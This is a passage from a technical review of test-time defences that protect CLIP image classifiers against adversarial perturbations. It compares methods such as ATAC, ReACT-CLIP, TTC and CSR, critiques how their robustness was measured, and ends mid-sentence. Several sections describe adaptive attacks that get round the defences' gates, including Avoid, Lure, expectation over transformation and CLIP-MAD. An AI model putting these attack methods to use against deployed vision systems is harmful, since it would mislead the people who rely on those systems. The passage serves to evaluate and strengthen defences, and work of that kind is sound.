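Here η_i is standard Gaussian noise, σ is its strength, and α is the size of the correction. With α = 1 the result is the anchor, so the method just averages over views. With α > 1 the result lies past the anchor in the same direction.

A two-dimensional example shows why this can help. Let the text vector for "cat" point along the first axis and the one for "dog" along the second, so that the coordinates are proportional to the similarities. An attacked photograph of a cat has the features (0.60, 0.80), and its noisy copies average (0.68, 0.72):

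| | Cat | Dog | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | 0.60 | 0.80 | dog |
| α = 1 | 0.68 | 0.72 | dog |
| α = 2 | 0.76 | 0.64 | cat |

The noise has weakened the attack but not enough to change the label, whereas going twice as far does change it. Suppose the features were (0.80, 0.60) before the attack. In that case the noise undid 40% of the attacker's shift, and α = 1/0.4 = 2.5 would undo all of it. In general, if the noise removes a share s of the shift and has no other effect, the ideal correction is α = 1/s. The defender doesn't know s, which varies with the image and the attack.

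The same correction can cause a clean image to be misclassified. Suppose a clean photograph of a cat has the features (0.72, 0.69), close to the boundary. If noise moves the average to (0.71, 0.70), the anchor still gives "cat", but correcting with α = 2 moves the features to (0.70, 0.71) and changes the label to "dog". AOM has no gate and corrects every image. In tests by Malik and colleagues, with α = 1.2 and σ = 0.1, it lowered average clean accuracy over 12 datasets from 66.5% to 50.6%.

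### Displacements that agree

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, use the direction of the shifts both to correct the features and to decide whether they need correcting. ATAC makes five copies of the image, one flipped horizontally and four rotated by ±15° and ±30°. For each copy x_i it computes the displacement d_i from the original features, then the average displacement and the agreement A:

$$d_i=f(x_i)-f(x),\qquad \bar d=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^5 d_i,\qquad A=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^5\cos(d_i,\bar d)$$

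Su and Balogh print the subtraction in the opposite order, which would move the features away from the altered copies and contradict their own description.

On a clean image, the rotations and the flip shift the features in different directions. On an attacked image, they all weaken the same perturbation, so the displacements share a component that points back towards the original class. ATAC corrects the features only if A exceeds 0.85. Five displacements of equal length at right angles to each other would give A = 1/√5, or about 0.45. If the displacements also share a component, A exceeds 0.85 once that component is about 1.4 times as long as each displacement's individual component.

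The corrected vector is f(x) + 7d̄, rescaled to length 1. This is AOM's formula with α = 7 and an anchor made from the flipped and rotated copies. For the attacked cat in the example, it gives (1.16, 0.24), or (0.98, 0.20) after rescaling. The similarity to "cat" is now 0.98, higher than the 0.80 it had before the attack. Such overshooting helps explain why, over 13 datasets at ε = 4/255, ATAC labelled a higher share of attacked images correctly (80.9%) than undefended CLIP does of clean ones (62.6%). Su and Balogh attribute the higher accuracy to information about the true label that the attack leaves in the image.

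Transformations that move pixels matter most for ATAC too. Replacing its flip and rotations with colour changes cut robust accuracy from 76.6% to 2.7% on samples from five datasets. Adding a vertical flip and more rotations to the original set lowered robust accuracy to 66.4%, possibly because the extra displacements agreed less and the gate opened less often.

ATAC is fast because it needs no gradients. In Su and Balogh's test of 1,000 images on an RTX A6000 GPU, CLIP took 3.6 seconds, ATAC 18.4, TTC 20.7 and R-TPT 916.

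In *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) arrived at nearly the same method, which they call DBD. It uses 31 transformations, including crops, JPEG compression and blurring, and keeps the 16 images with the lowest-entropy predictions. When the displacements agree, DBD moves the features along the average displacement by a multiple of its length. When they don't, it replaces the original features with the average of the selected views, so it alters the features of clean images too.

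### A correction fitted to each image

AOM and ATAC use the same α for every image. Malik and colleagues found that stronger attacks need more noise in the anchor, while more noise also lowers clean accuracy. Their method, ReACT-CLIP, estimates the right amount for each image from the two regimes described in *Beyond False Stability*. It adds weak noise (σ = 0.02) and stronger noise (σ = 0.05), measures the distance the features move in each case and computes the relative increase:

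$$r(x)=\frac{d_{\text{high}}-d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}},\qquad \sigma(x)=0.03+0.042\,r(x)$$

The anchor then uses ten copies with noise of strength σ(x), and α is 2. Suppose the features of a clean image move by 0.25 under weak noise and 0.35 under stronger noise. Then r is 0.4 and σ is 0.047, or about 12 colour levels. If the features of an attacked image move by 0.20 and 0.50, r is 1.5 and σ is 0.093, or about 24 levels. False stability makes the denominator of r smaller for attacked images, and so raises r further.

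ReACT-CLIP's gate adds a second measurement, J, to r. J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between CLIP's predictions before and after a mild augmentation, much like the stability score in SS-TPT. ReACT-CLIP corrects the image only if r + J is at least 0.7. The results over 12 datasets were:

| Noise in the anchor | Gate | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.1 | r | 62.7% | 47.4% | 46.9% |
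| Fitted to the image | r | 62.5% | 53.8% | 61.8% |
| Fitted to the image | r + J | 65.4% | 58.5% | 61.0% |

The first two rows probably differ in α as well as in the noise. The top row matches the results for DefendCLIP, an earlier method that used α = 1.2, whereas ReACT-CLIP uses 2, so some of the 15-point gain at 4/255 may come from the larger α.

Two features of the test also favour the defence. Malik and colleagues fitted the formula for σ(x) to attacked images from Caltech256, one of the 12 test datasets. They also attacked only the images that CLIP had classified correctly. The rest, about a third, went through the defence without being attacked, and any that it corrected count towards its robust accuracy.

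### What the gate adds

Like R-TPT, most of these methods use altered views as evidence about the image before the attack. But R-TPT processes every image in the same way, attacked or not, whereas a gate limits the damage that a correction does to clean images:

| Defence | Measurement | Corrects when it is | Otherwise classifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Drift under weak noise | low | the image with random noise |
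| MAC | Drift of each view under augmentation | high, with a gradual transition | the views, almost unchanged |
| ATAC | Agreement of the displacements | high | the original image |
| ReACT-CLIP | Rise in drift from weak to stronger noise, plus change in prediction | high | the original image |

DefendCLIP (Brahma and Biswas, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of a gate's effect. It applies AOM's correction only when r is at least 0.35. Malik and colleagues ran the same code with and without this gate. The gate raised clean accuracy from 50.6% to 62.7% but lowered robust accuracy at ε = 1/255 from 55.9% to 47.4%, because it missed some attacked images. It therefore improves overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 59% of incoming images are attacked, and the share is probably far lower in most applications.

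A more accurate gate reduces this trade-off. Among images that CLIP originally classifies correctly, DefendCLIP's measurement left 74.2% of clean images alone and detected 85.2% of attacks at 1/255. ReACT-CLIP's combined score raised these figures to 95.4% and 93.2%. Both detected more than 99% of attacks at 4/255 and above.

Gates can help prompt tuning too. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik and colleagues tested three existing defences with and without a gate based on strong noise, attacking CLIP with 100 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255. The gate raised the mean of clean and robust accuracy over eight datasets from 68.8% to 73.2% for R-TPT, from 68.4% to 73.2% for AOM and from 65.7% to 71.4% for TTC. These improvements are more informative than the absolute levels, because TTC averaged just 45.7% (60.1% clean, 31.3% robust) in the later ReACT-CLIP tests, under a 100-step attack with the same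 budget. The datasets overlap only in part, but the gap is large enough to suggest that TTC was set up differently.

All these detection rates are for attackers who ignored the gate. An attacker who knows about the gate can also try to make the attacked image look clean.

### Beyond classification

*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (CSR), by Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), relies on a blurred copy of the image. They removed more and more fine detail from 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The features of clean images changed gradually, even with random noise of up to 4/255, while those of attacked images changed abruptly, even at ε = 1/255. CLIP is especially sensitive to fine detail, so attacks concentrate their changes there. Attacks restricted to coarse patterns needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as fine-detail attacks did at 2/255, and they left visible waves in the image.

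CSR compares the features of the image with those of its blurred copy x_low. If their cosine similarity is above a threshold, it returns the image unaltered. Otherwise it takes a few PGD steps to find a perturbation δ that raises

$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x_{\text{low}})\big)-\lambda\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big).$$

The second term pushes the features away from the attacked ones, as TTC does, and the first gives them a target to move towards, which TTC lacks. Classifying the blurred copy directly would be simpler, but blurring also removes details that distinguish similar classes. Nie and colleagues report that, averaged over 16 classification datasets, the method improves on the best earlier defence by 6.9 points under PGD and by 18.1 points under the stronger version of PGD from AutoAttack.

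CSR returns a corrected image and doesn't use class names, so it can run in front of other vision systems. Nie and colleagues report that it also works for semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel), image captioning and visual question answering. Prompt-tuning defences don't transfer as easily, because their entropy loss needs a fixed list of classes. ATAC and AOM don't need such a list to make their corrections, but they correct a single feature vector for the whole image. Segmentation and captioning models usually need separate features for each part of the image, which they can compute from a corrected image.

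## What tests with a defence-unaware attacker show, 2025 to 2026

Nearly all the robust accuracies published for CLIP's test-time defences were measured against defence-unaware attacks. The testers run PGD on undefended CLIP, pass the resulting images to the defended system and count how often it returns the true label. In an appendix to the ReACT-CLIP paper, Malik and colleagues describe an attacker who has CLIP's weights, the prompt template and the class names, but doesn't know the defence's noise levels, its gate threshold or even that there is a defence. They list six earlier methods tested this way: R-TPT, TTC, AOM, DefendCLIP, MAC and DOC (a variant of TTC that searches in more varied directions). In their paper on CSR, Nie and colleagues also define the attack on CLIP's two encoders alone.

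Malik and colleagues chose this setting because it makes their results comparable with earlier ones and because it matches a situation in which attackers can download CLIP but can't see what a particular user has added to it. Such attackers surely exist, for example people who make images against the public model with no specific system in mind. Malik and colleagues also describe the setting as symmetrical, since the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget either. But the defender must choose a defence before the images arrive, while the attacker can often try several images and see which work.

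### The same defences on three CLIP models

*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) contains one of the broadest comparisons of this kind. It also presents its own defence, BaP, which edits one weight matrix inside CLIP so that the internal changes typical of an attack produce a strong signal in a direction the defender has chosen. If the signal exceeds a threshold, BaP corrects the image with a few gradient steps. The name refers to backdoors, hidden rules that an attacker plants in a network and that a particular trigger sets off, because in BaP the defender plants such a rule.

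The table gives clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet under PGD-10 at ε = 1/255:

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.8% / 0.2% | 63.9% / 0.0% | 68.1% / 0.6% |
| TTE | 61.3% / 24.1% | 66.2% / 23.2% | 71.5% / 32.4% |
| TTC | 44.0% / 24.6% | 40.9% / 27.8% | 54.7% / 35.8% |
| Anti-Adversary | 55.7% / 10.8% | 61.5% / 23.9% | 68.0% / 37.1% |
| Low-pass filter | 52.0% / 17.4% | 58.1% / 30.5% | 64.2% / 43.2% |
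| R-TPT | 57.4% / 30.2% | 66.7% / 51.0% | 71.2% / 60.0% |
| BaP | 53.4% / 43.6% | 60.3% / 39.6% | 65.9% / 60.7% |

With the largest CLIP model, R-TPT reaches 60.0% accuracy, far above TTE's 32.4% and TTC's 35.8%. With the smallest, R-TPT's accuracy is only half as high, and it leads the other two by about six points. A defence's accuracy figure therefore means little without the name of the CLIP model.

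Two rows show that this attack is easy to resist. The low-pass filter only blurs the image, yet it does better than TTE and TTC with the two larger models. Anti-Adversary gains 36.5 points with ViT-L/14, although it only reinforces the label CLIP already predicts and so should restore almost no correct answers. The gain probably comes from steps large enough to disrupt the perturbation by accident.

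### Attacks that look equally strong on CLIP

Undefended CLIP is also a poor instrument for choosing the attack. Wang and colleagues ran seven attacks on ImageNet with ViT-B/16 at ε = 4/255, each for 50 steps. They differ in their objective and in the optimiser, which was either ordinary PGD or the version with automatic step sizes from AutoAttack (APGD):

| Objective | Optimiser | CLIP | TTC | BaP |
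|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the similarity to the correct text | PGD | 0.0% | 2.7% | 34.6% |
| | APGD | 0.0% | 0.3% | 35.1% |
| Reach a chosen wrong class, cross-entropy | PGD | 0.0% | 25.4% | 36.1% |
| | APGD | 0.0% | 6.2% | 36.9% |
| Reach a chosen wrong class, score differences | PGD | 0.0% | 6.8% | 39.3% |
| Move the features away from the clean ones | PGD | 0.1% | 10.2% | 42.4% |
| | APGD | 0.0% | 1.6% | 40.0% |

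All seven attacks reduce CLIP's accuracy to practically zero, but they differ widely against TTC, whose accuracy ranges from 0.3% to 25.4%. BaP's accuracy varies much less. If the most successful attack is chosen for each image, robust accuracy is at most 0.3% for TTC and 34.6% for BaP. None of the seven attacks takes TTC's counterattack into account.

### A sweep over perturbation budgets

Most papers test one or two budgets. Malik and colleagues tested four on ImageNet and its four variants, using ViT-B/32, PGD-10 and five randomly chosen images per class:

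| | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 35.60% | 24.06% | 13.75% | 4.63% | 2.85% |
| DOC | 35.66% | 33.16% | 22.41% | 7.21% | 4.15% |
| MAC | 47.49% | 15.65% | 23.03% | 10.73% | 5.03% |
| DefendCLIP | 43.56% | 34.74% | 28.41% | 10.05% | 4.16% |
| AOM | 39.07% | 40.50% | 31.32% | 12.68% | 6.79% |
| SS-TPT | 50.67% | 39.75% | 25.99% | 18.20% | 10.38% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 45.78% | 41.34% | 42.97% | 41.50% | 41.84% |

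Malik and colleagues conclude that a correction of fixed strength works only against a narrow range of attacks, whereas ReACT-CLIP adjusts to each image and keeps its accuracy between 41% and 43%. On their 12 other datasets, it still had 58.9% accuracy at ε = 32/255, compared with 4.8% for the best of the other defences. These results are convincing as a description of how the methods respond to PGD on undefended CLIP, but much less so as a measurement of robustness, because some of the curves behave in ways that true robust accuracy cannot.

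### Why robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget

An attacker who may change each colour value by four levels may also change it by only one. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is therefore allowed at 4/255 too, and a minimum over a larger set can't be higher than the minimum over a smaller set it contains. If R(ε) is the true robust accuracy, then

$$R(16/255)\le R(8/255)\le R(4/255)\le R(1/255)\le R(0),$$

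where R(0) is the defended system's accuracy on clean images. Each measured value M(ε) is an upper bound on R(ε), so a sweep gives a tighter bound than any single test:

$$R(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\min_{\varepsilon'\le\varepsilon} M(\varepsilon').$$

Any perturbation allowed at a smaller budget is also allowed at a larger one, so robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. An attack at a smaller budget had already reduced MAC's accuracy to 15.65%, so its robust accuracy at 4/255 is at most 15.65%, not the measured 23.03%. The attack at 4/255 missed perturbations, already found at the smaller budget, that fool MAC on at least 7.4% of the images. The same rule lowers the upper bound on ReACT-CLIP's robust accuracy to 41.34% at all four budgets, and the bound on AOM's at 1/255 to its clean accuracy of 39.07%.

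Carlini and colleagues' 2019 advice on evaluating defences includes checking that accuracy falls as the attack budget grows. If accuracy rises instead, this proves that the attack at the larger budget was not the worst case. Even under a worst-case attack, accuracy could in principle stay level for a while before it falls. But ReACT-CLIP's curve is flat from a budget of one colour level to one of 32, an eighth of the whole range, and over the 12 datasets its accuracy rises from 58.5% at 1/255 to 61.0% at 4/255. With more than 142,000 test images, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. It is more plausible that this attack stopped getting more effective than that no attack could benefit from the extra 31 levels.

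Larger attacks can be easier to handle because of how these defences work. PGD pushes the features as far as its budget allows, even long after CLIP's label has changed. ReACT-CLIP's gate misses about 7% of attacks at 1/255 but hardly any at 4/255, because the larger perturbation reacts more strongly to noise. MAC's counterattack also gets stronger as the features drift further, so an attacker who knew how these defences work would stop earlier.

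AOM has no gate, so its result needs a different explanation. It is more accurate on slightly attacked images than on clean ones, sometimes much more. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy is 55.1% without an attack and 74.3% with one at 4/255. AOM's correction pushes a clean image in a more or less accidental direction, which often damages it. An attacked image has already been shifted away from its true class, and the correction reverses that shift.

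### Longer attacks do less damage

The number of attack steps allows a similar check. Malik and colleagues repeated the test with PGD-100 on nine of their 12 datasets to rule out that the gains came from a weak ten-step attack. Averaging their per-dataset results over those nine datasets at ε = 4/255 gives:

| | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 23.4% | 31.3% |
| DOC | 33.1% | 43.0% |
| MAC | 33.2% | 48.6% |
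| SS-TPT | 36.9% | 41.1% |
| DefendCLIP | 48.0% | 58.0% |
| AOM | 50.9% | 61.1% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 60.3% | 63.7% |

All seven defences do better against the longer attack. On pet breeds, MAC's accuracy rises from 39.7% to 69.9%. Against a 100-step attack at 16/255, ReACT-CLIP averages 64.25%, compared with 64.59% on clean images. On five of the nine datasets, it is slightly more accurate under attack than on clean images.

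More steps can't weaken an attack that optimises the right objective, apart from small random variations. Here the extra 90 steps optimise the wrong one, fitting the perturbation more closely to undefended CLIP, much as the iterative attacks of 2017 fitted one network and one image position. Malik and colleagues observed this effect in their own measurements, where the signal that sets the strength of ReACT-CLIP's correction was larger under PGD-100 than under PGD-10 at the same budget. The longer test therefore doesn't rule out a weak attack. For all seven defences, the ten-step attack gives the tighter bound on robustness.

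### Label leakage

A related error, which Malik and colleagues call label leakage, comes from attacking images that CLIP already gets wrong. It can push a defence's reported robust accuracy above CLIP's clean accuracy.

PGD needs the true label because it raises the loss for that label, whether or not CLIP predicted it before the attack. When CLIP already misclassifies an image, the attack is pointless, but it still moves the image's features away from the true class. A defence that estimates and reverses this shift moves the features back, and if it overshoots slightly, CLIP classifies the image correctly for the first time.

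Take a photograph of a cat that CLIP narrowly misclassifies as a dog. As before, the two coordinates are proportional to the similarities to "cat" and "dog":

| | Cat | Dog | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.69 | 0.72 | dog |
| After the attack on "cat" | 0.55 | 0.84 | dog |
| Average of noisy copies | 0.63 | 0.77 | dog |
| Correction with α = 2 | 0.72 | 0.70 | cat |

The noise undoes 60% of the attacker's shift, so doubling the correction undoes 120% of it. The extra 20% moves the features past their original position and over the boundary. Without the attack, there would have been no shift to reverse, and the photograph would probably still have been classified as a "dog".

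Malik and colleagues measured the effect for AOM and DefendCLIP. CLIP misclassifies roughly a third of the images in their 12 datasets. When they attacked these images and then applied the correction, CLIP classified up to about two thirds of them correctly. Without the attack, DefendCLIP's correction fixed almost none of them. This comparison isolates the cause well because only the attack differs.

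The inflation depends on the strength of the correction. At DefendCLIP's published setting (α = 1.2), attacking all images rather than only those CLIP gets right raises reported robust accuracy by the following amounts:

| Budget | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, in percentage points | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

With α = 2.4 and well-chosen noise, the reported accuracies reach 73.5%, 81.9%, 80.6% and 85.3% at the same four budgets, although CLIP's clean accuracy is 66.5%. A researcher who tuned α on such figures would always choose the largest value tried. ATAC, which uses α = 7, fits this pattern, with 80.9% accuracy under attack compared with CLIP's 62.6% on clean images. BaP may show a milder version of the pattern. With ViT-B/16, its accuracy rises under attack from 20.7% to 22.4% on aircraft and from 48.6% to 52.8% on microscope images of tissue. CLIP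 often misclassifies both kinds of image, and Malik and colleagues found the most leakage under these conditions.

They propose attacking only the images that CLIP classifies correctly and passing the others to the defence unaltered. This removes the leakage as they define it, but in their corrected results AOM still does better under attack than without one. The attack also encodes the direction of the true class in images that CLIP originally classified correctly. If AOM's correction would have caused the clean version of such an image to be misclassified, the attack can lead AOM to the correct class instead.

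A stricter rule would cover both cases by counting an image as robust only if the defended system labels it correctly with and without the perturbation. The argument is the same as for the check on budgets, because leaving the image alone is one of the attacker's options. The rule would also stop a defence from getting credit for an image it labels correctly only because nobody attacked it.

### Comparisons with adversarially fine-tuned CLIP

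Papers on test-time defences often include adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP in the same table. The two most common are TeCoA, which trains the image encoder on attacked images and their class texts, and FARE, which needs no labels. Malik and colleagues report these averages over 12 datasets with ViT-B/32 and PGD-10:

| | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.2% | 26.4% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
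| FARE | 54.4% | 22.8% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| TTC | 62.6% | 32.4% | 23.3% | 5.5% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4% | 58.5% | 61.0% | 59.8% |

At 4/255, ReACT-CLIP's reported robust accuracy is 13 times TeCoA's, but the two figures almost certainly measure different things. A fine-tuned model such as TeCoA has no separate defence, so running PGD on it attacks the whole system. Its robust accuracy therefore estimates the worst case and, as expected of such an estimate, falls steadily towards zero as the perturbation limit grows. The figures for TTC and ReACT-CLIP measure how well perturbations made against undefended CLIP transfer to the defended systems.

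The paper doesn't state whose gradients produced the images for TeCoA and FARE, but the scores are so low that they were almost certainly the models' own. This matters because in Sheng and colleagues' tests of R-TPT, TeCoA scored 13.1% under a direct attack but 32.2% on images most likely made for ordinary CLIP. FARE scored 40.3% on those images, higher than R-TPT, while Malik and colleagues report 0.9% for FARE at the same budget. The datasets differ, and the training settings may too, but the choice of attack is the most plausible reason for most of the gap.

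A paper can therefore make fine-tuning look either better or much worse than a test-time defence even if every measurement is correct. The same caution applies to the charts in which Nie and colleagues compare FARE with TTC and CSR, under PGD at 1/255 and a stronger attack at 4/255. Computing every attack on ordinary CLIP would treat the systems alike, but it favours the fine-tuned models because their weights differ from those used to compute the attack. A comparison estimates the same quantity for both kinds of defence only if it attacks each complete system with that system's own gradients, and attacks the test-time defence as carefully as the fine-tuned model.

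Test-time defences have an advantage in clean accuracy, which is measured without an attack and so doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. In Malik and colleagues' tests, TeCoA loses 23 percentage points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary CLIP and FARE loses 12, while the test-time defence ReACT-CLIP loses about one.

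## Attacks that take the defence into account, 2025 to 2026

Sheng and colleagues compute every attack in their tests of R-TPT on CLIP alone, because they argue that an attacker can obtain the model but doesn't know the text prompt or the defence the user has added to it. Few organisations can afford to train their own CLIP, they reason, so most download one of a small number of public versions, and an attacker can download the same one.

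This argument treats the model as public and the defence as secret, but the reasons for treating the model as public also apply to the defence. An organisation that can't train CLIP will probably take its defence from the literature rather than invent one, and Sheng and colleagues published R-TPT's code. Su and Balogh, who proposed ATAC, take the opposite position that a proper evaluation of a test-time defence must include attacks designed against it. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, which allows a secret key but not a secret method. R-TPT already has something like a key, because it draws new random views for every image and no attacker can know them in advance, so the dispute is only about the method. If an attacker learns the key, the defender can draw new random numbers at once, but few defenders have a second method ready if the first becomes known.

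### An attacker who only guesses

An attacker can prepare for R-TPT without having heard of it. Many defences for CLIP combine predictions on altered copies of the image. An attacker who guesses this much can look for a perturbation that still works after random cropping:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_{t\sim\text{crops}}\ L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

Here f is undefended CLIP with an ordinary prompt. The attack is expectation over transformation (EOT) and uses no knowledge of the prompt tuning or the weights. With 100 steps and 16 crops per step, it needs 1,600 forward and backward passes through the image encoder. Nie and colleagues measured 3.4 milliseconds for a CLIP prediction on an RTX 4090. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward one, the attack takes roughly 16 seconds per image.

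The attack targets the average over views and the reliability weights. These provide most of R-TPT's robustness, but they fail if the perturbation remains effective in most of the views.

Whether such perturbations exist at ε = 1/255 or 4/255 is an open question. A single perturbation would have to fool CLIP on dozens of views, which AugMix distorts further. In the nearest published test, from the TAPT paper, Wang and colleagues used random transformations and got about the same accuracy as with plain PGD. But TAPT takes its prediction from a tuned prompt rather than an average over views, so we can infer little about R-TPT from this result.

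The attacker's goal matters too. Su and Balogh changed it in several ways, without using any knowledge of ATAC, and measured average accuracy over six datasets:

| Attack | CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| The same, stopped at CLIP's first mistake | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| Move the features away from the clean ones, without using the label | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| Reach a chosen wrong class | 0.2% | 35.4% |
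| PGD, ε = 127.5/255 | 0.0% | 88.7% |

The attack without labels is the weakest against CLIP but more than halves ATAC's accuracy. Su and Balogh's explanation is that ordinary PGD leaves information about the true label in the image. The three attacks in the middle rows push less far or in a less informative direction.

The bottom row greatly overstates the true robust accuracy. An attacker with a budget of 127.5/255 can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey, since no colour value is more than 127.5 levels from the middle of the range. ATAC would have to give all these identical images the same label. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, its true robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most about 10%, but the measured value was 98.3%. Su and Balogh included this attack to test their explanation, not to measure robustness, but the result shows how far an attack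 on undefended CLIP can fall short of the worst case.

### The measurement as the weak point

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) reports that six recent test-time defences for CLIP, all presented as state of the art, fail under basic adaptive attacks, and that the original papers substantially overestimated the defences' robustness.

It traces the failures to a feature that the six have in common. Each takes a measurement that is supposed to differ between clean and attacked images, and uses it to decide whether to keep CLIP's prediction or change it. If m(x) is the measurement, f(x) CLIP's own prediction and g(x) the corrected one, such a defence has the form

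$$F(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } m(x) \text{ looks clean},\\ g(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If an attacked image passes as clean, the defence returns CLIP's own prediction, and CLIP has almost no robustness. The strength of the defence therefore depends on how hard it is to manipulate the measurement that identifies clean images. TTC illustrates this, whether or not it is one of the six. It treats an image as clean if weak noise moves the image's features by at least 0.2 of their length, a ratio called the drift. An attacked image with a drift of 0.15 triggers the counterattack, but if the attacker finds another perturbation that also fools CLIP and has a drift of 0.21, TTC doesn't counterattack.

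The high detection rates published for gates don't rule this out, because they come from tests with attackers who ignored the gate. The paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD (for "Manipulating Assumed Difference"), produces a wider range of attacked images, including ones that don't show the expected difference. It avoids the heavy computation of full gradients, and an attacker can combine it with existing attacks. In tests on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of various test-time defences.

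The paper's abstract does not name the six defences or give their accuracies. Its description fits defences with a gate, which R-TPT and TAPT lack because they process every image in the same way. The abstract does not show that the six include either of these or any other prompt-tuning defence, so the result is not evidence against R-TPT and TAPT in particular, but it also doesn't suggest that they would do better.

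### Two attacks on ATAC and TTC

Su and Balogh published adaptive tests of their own defence, with accuracies for each dataset. Their attacker knows ATAC's transformations, its gate threshold and the size of its correction. The gate is a yes-or-no decision and has no usable gradient, so they replaced it with a steep but smooth function of the agreement A between the displacements:

$$\text{share of the correction applied}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-40(A-0.85)}}$$

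The share is 12% at A = 0.80, 50% at the threshold of 0.85 and 88% at A = 0.90. The attacker can now follow gradients through the whole defence, and has two options:

- **Avoid** the correction. Fool undefended CLIP while keeping A low, so that the gate stays shut.
- **Lure** the defence into correcting. Raise A so that the gate opens, and choose the perturbation so that the corrected features give a wrong class.

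They also ran both types of attack on TTC, whose gate opens when the drift is low. The Lure attack on TTC follows a proposal by Xing and colleagues, who developed TTC, and Su and Balogh added the Avoid attack. The table gives accuracy at ε = 4/255, with PGD on undefended CLIP for comparison:

| | TTC, PGD | TTC, Avoid | TTC, Lure | ATAC, PGD | ATAC, Avoid | ATAC, Lure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
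| CIFAR-100 | 9.1% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 86.3% | 11.3% | 5.8% |
| Caltech256 | 27.3% | 8.8% | 4.6% | 90.9% | 47.5% | 15.8% |
| Pets | 24.6% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 45.8% | 10.8% |
| Cars | 12.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Satellite images | 13.6% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 66.6% | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Textures | 11.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 76.1% | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| Average | 16.5% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 79.7% | 24.6% | 7.7% |

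The bottom row averages the six results above it. The averages printed in the paper differ from these by up to three points, which doesn't affect the conclusion. All the accuracies under adaptive attack are multiples of 1/240, so the sample from each dataset probably contained 240 images. With samples of that size, the random error in ATAC's 7.7% is less than one point.

TTC's counterattack had a budget of 4/255 in the comparison test but only 2/255 in the adaptive tests, so some of the drop may come from the weaker setting.

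Lure did more damage to ATAC than Avoid did on every dataset, so the correction was easier to exploit than the gate. Su and Balogh think Avoid's two aims conflict, because raising the loss tends to make the displacements agree, which opens the gate. They suspect Lure finds perturbations that survive ATAC's flip and rotations.

An extended version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, did not reveal most of this weakness. In the supplement, ATAC kept 57.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 40.0% on textures under AutoAttack, which was apparently run on undefended CLIP. The Lure attack reduced accuracy to 5.8% and 3.3%, respectively, with the same budget.

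The adaptive tests also remove ATAC's lead over adversarial fine-tuning. PMG-AFT, a fine-tuned CLIP, averages 7.6% robust accuracy on these six datasets at the same budget, almost certainly under a direct attack. ATAC appeared to be ten times as robust when tested against PGD on undefended CLIP, but the two are about equally robust when the attack targets ATAC's whole defence. More work on the attack could lower either figure. ATAC still has higher clean accuracy, at 57.3% compared with 34.1% for PMG-AFT.

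Su and Balogh describe ATAC's remaining robustness as nontrivial and better than TTC's. The test supports the comparison with TTC, subject to the qualification about its budget. It also shows that about nine tenths of the robust accuracy in the paper's main results depended on the attacker not expecting ATAC.

### Tests of the other defences

The adaptive test of TAPT also came from the defence's developers. Wang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 46.3% with an attack that doesn't trace the image's effect through the prompt tuning. The main tests of R-TPT, SS-TPT and A-TPT use only attacks on CLIP.

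Nie and colleagues tested CSR, the defence that compares an image with a blurred copy, against seven combinations of attack goal and optimiser on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. Its accuracy ranged from 45.0% to 60.3%. All seven attacks target CLIP rather than the defence, so the range shows how CSR's accuracy varies across attackers who are unaware of it.

They also looked for attacks that break CSR's main assumption, that the perturbation consists mostly of fine detail. These attacks don't respect the usual pixel budget:

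| | CLIP | TTC | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.9% | 40.9% | 62.5% |
| Patch in one corner | 0.0% | 30.0% | 57.3% |
| Colour change | 2.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% |

The patch is a 32-by-32-pixel square that the attacker can design freely. Blurring removes much of its effect, and CSR does well against it. The colour attack adjusts the colours of the whole image using a set of curves. Blurring leaves the new colours in place, so the blurred copy is as misleading as the attacked image and steers the correction towards the wrong class.

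Neither attack uses any knowledge of CSR, but the second suggests that an informed attacker would try to put the perturbation into coarse patterns that survive the blur. A small pixel budget makes this difficult, because coarse patterns do much less damage than fine detail at the same budget. CSR may therefore have some real robustness at small budgets.

Nie and colleagues add that the gradient for fooling CLIP partly opposes the gradient for keeping a perturbation coarse. This slows the search but doesn't rule out a perturbation that achieves both aims. The Avoid attack on ATAC involved a similar conflict and still reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 24.6%.

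### What a sound test of R-TPT would need

An attacked image affects R-TPT's answer through the features of its views, through the reliability weights and through the tuned prompt. In symbols, leaving out minor details of the optimiser,

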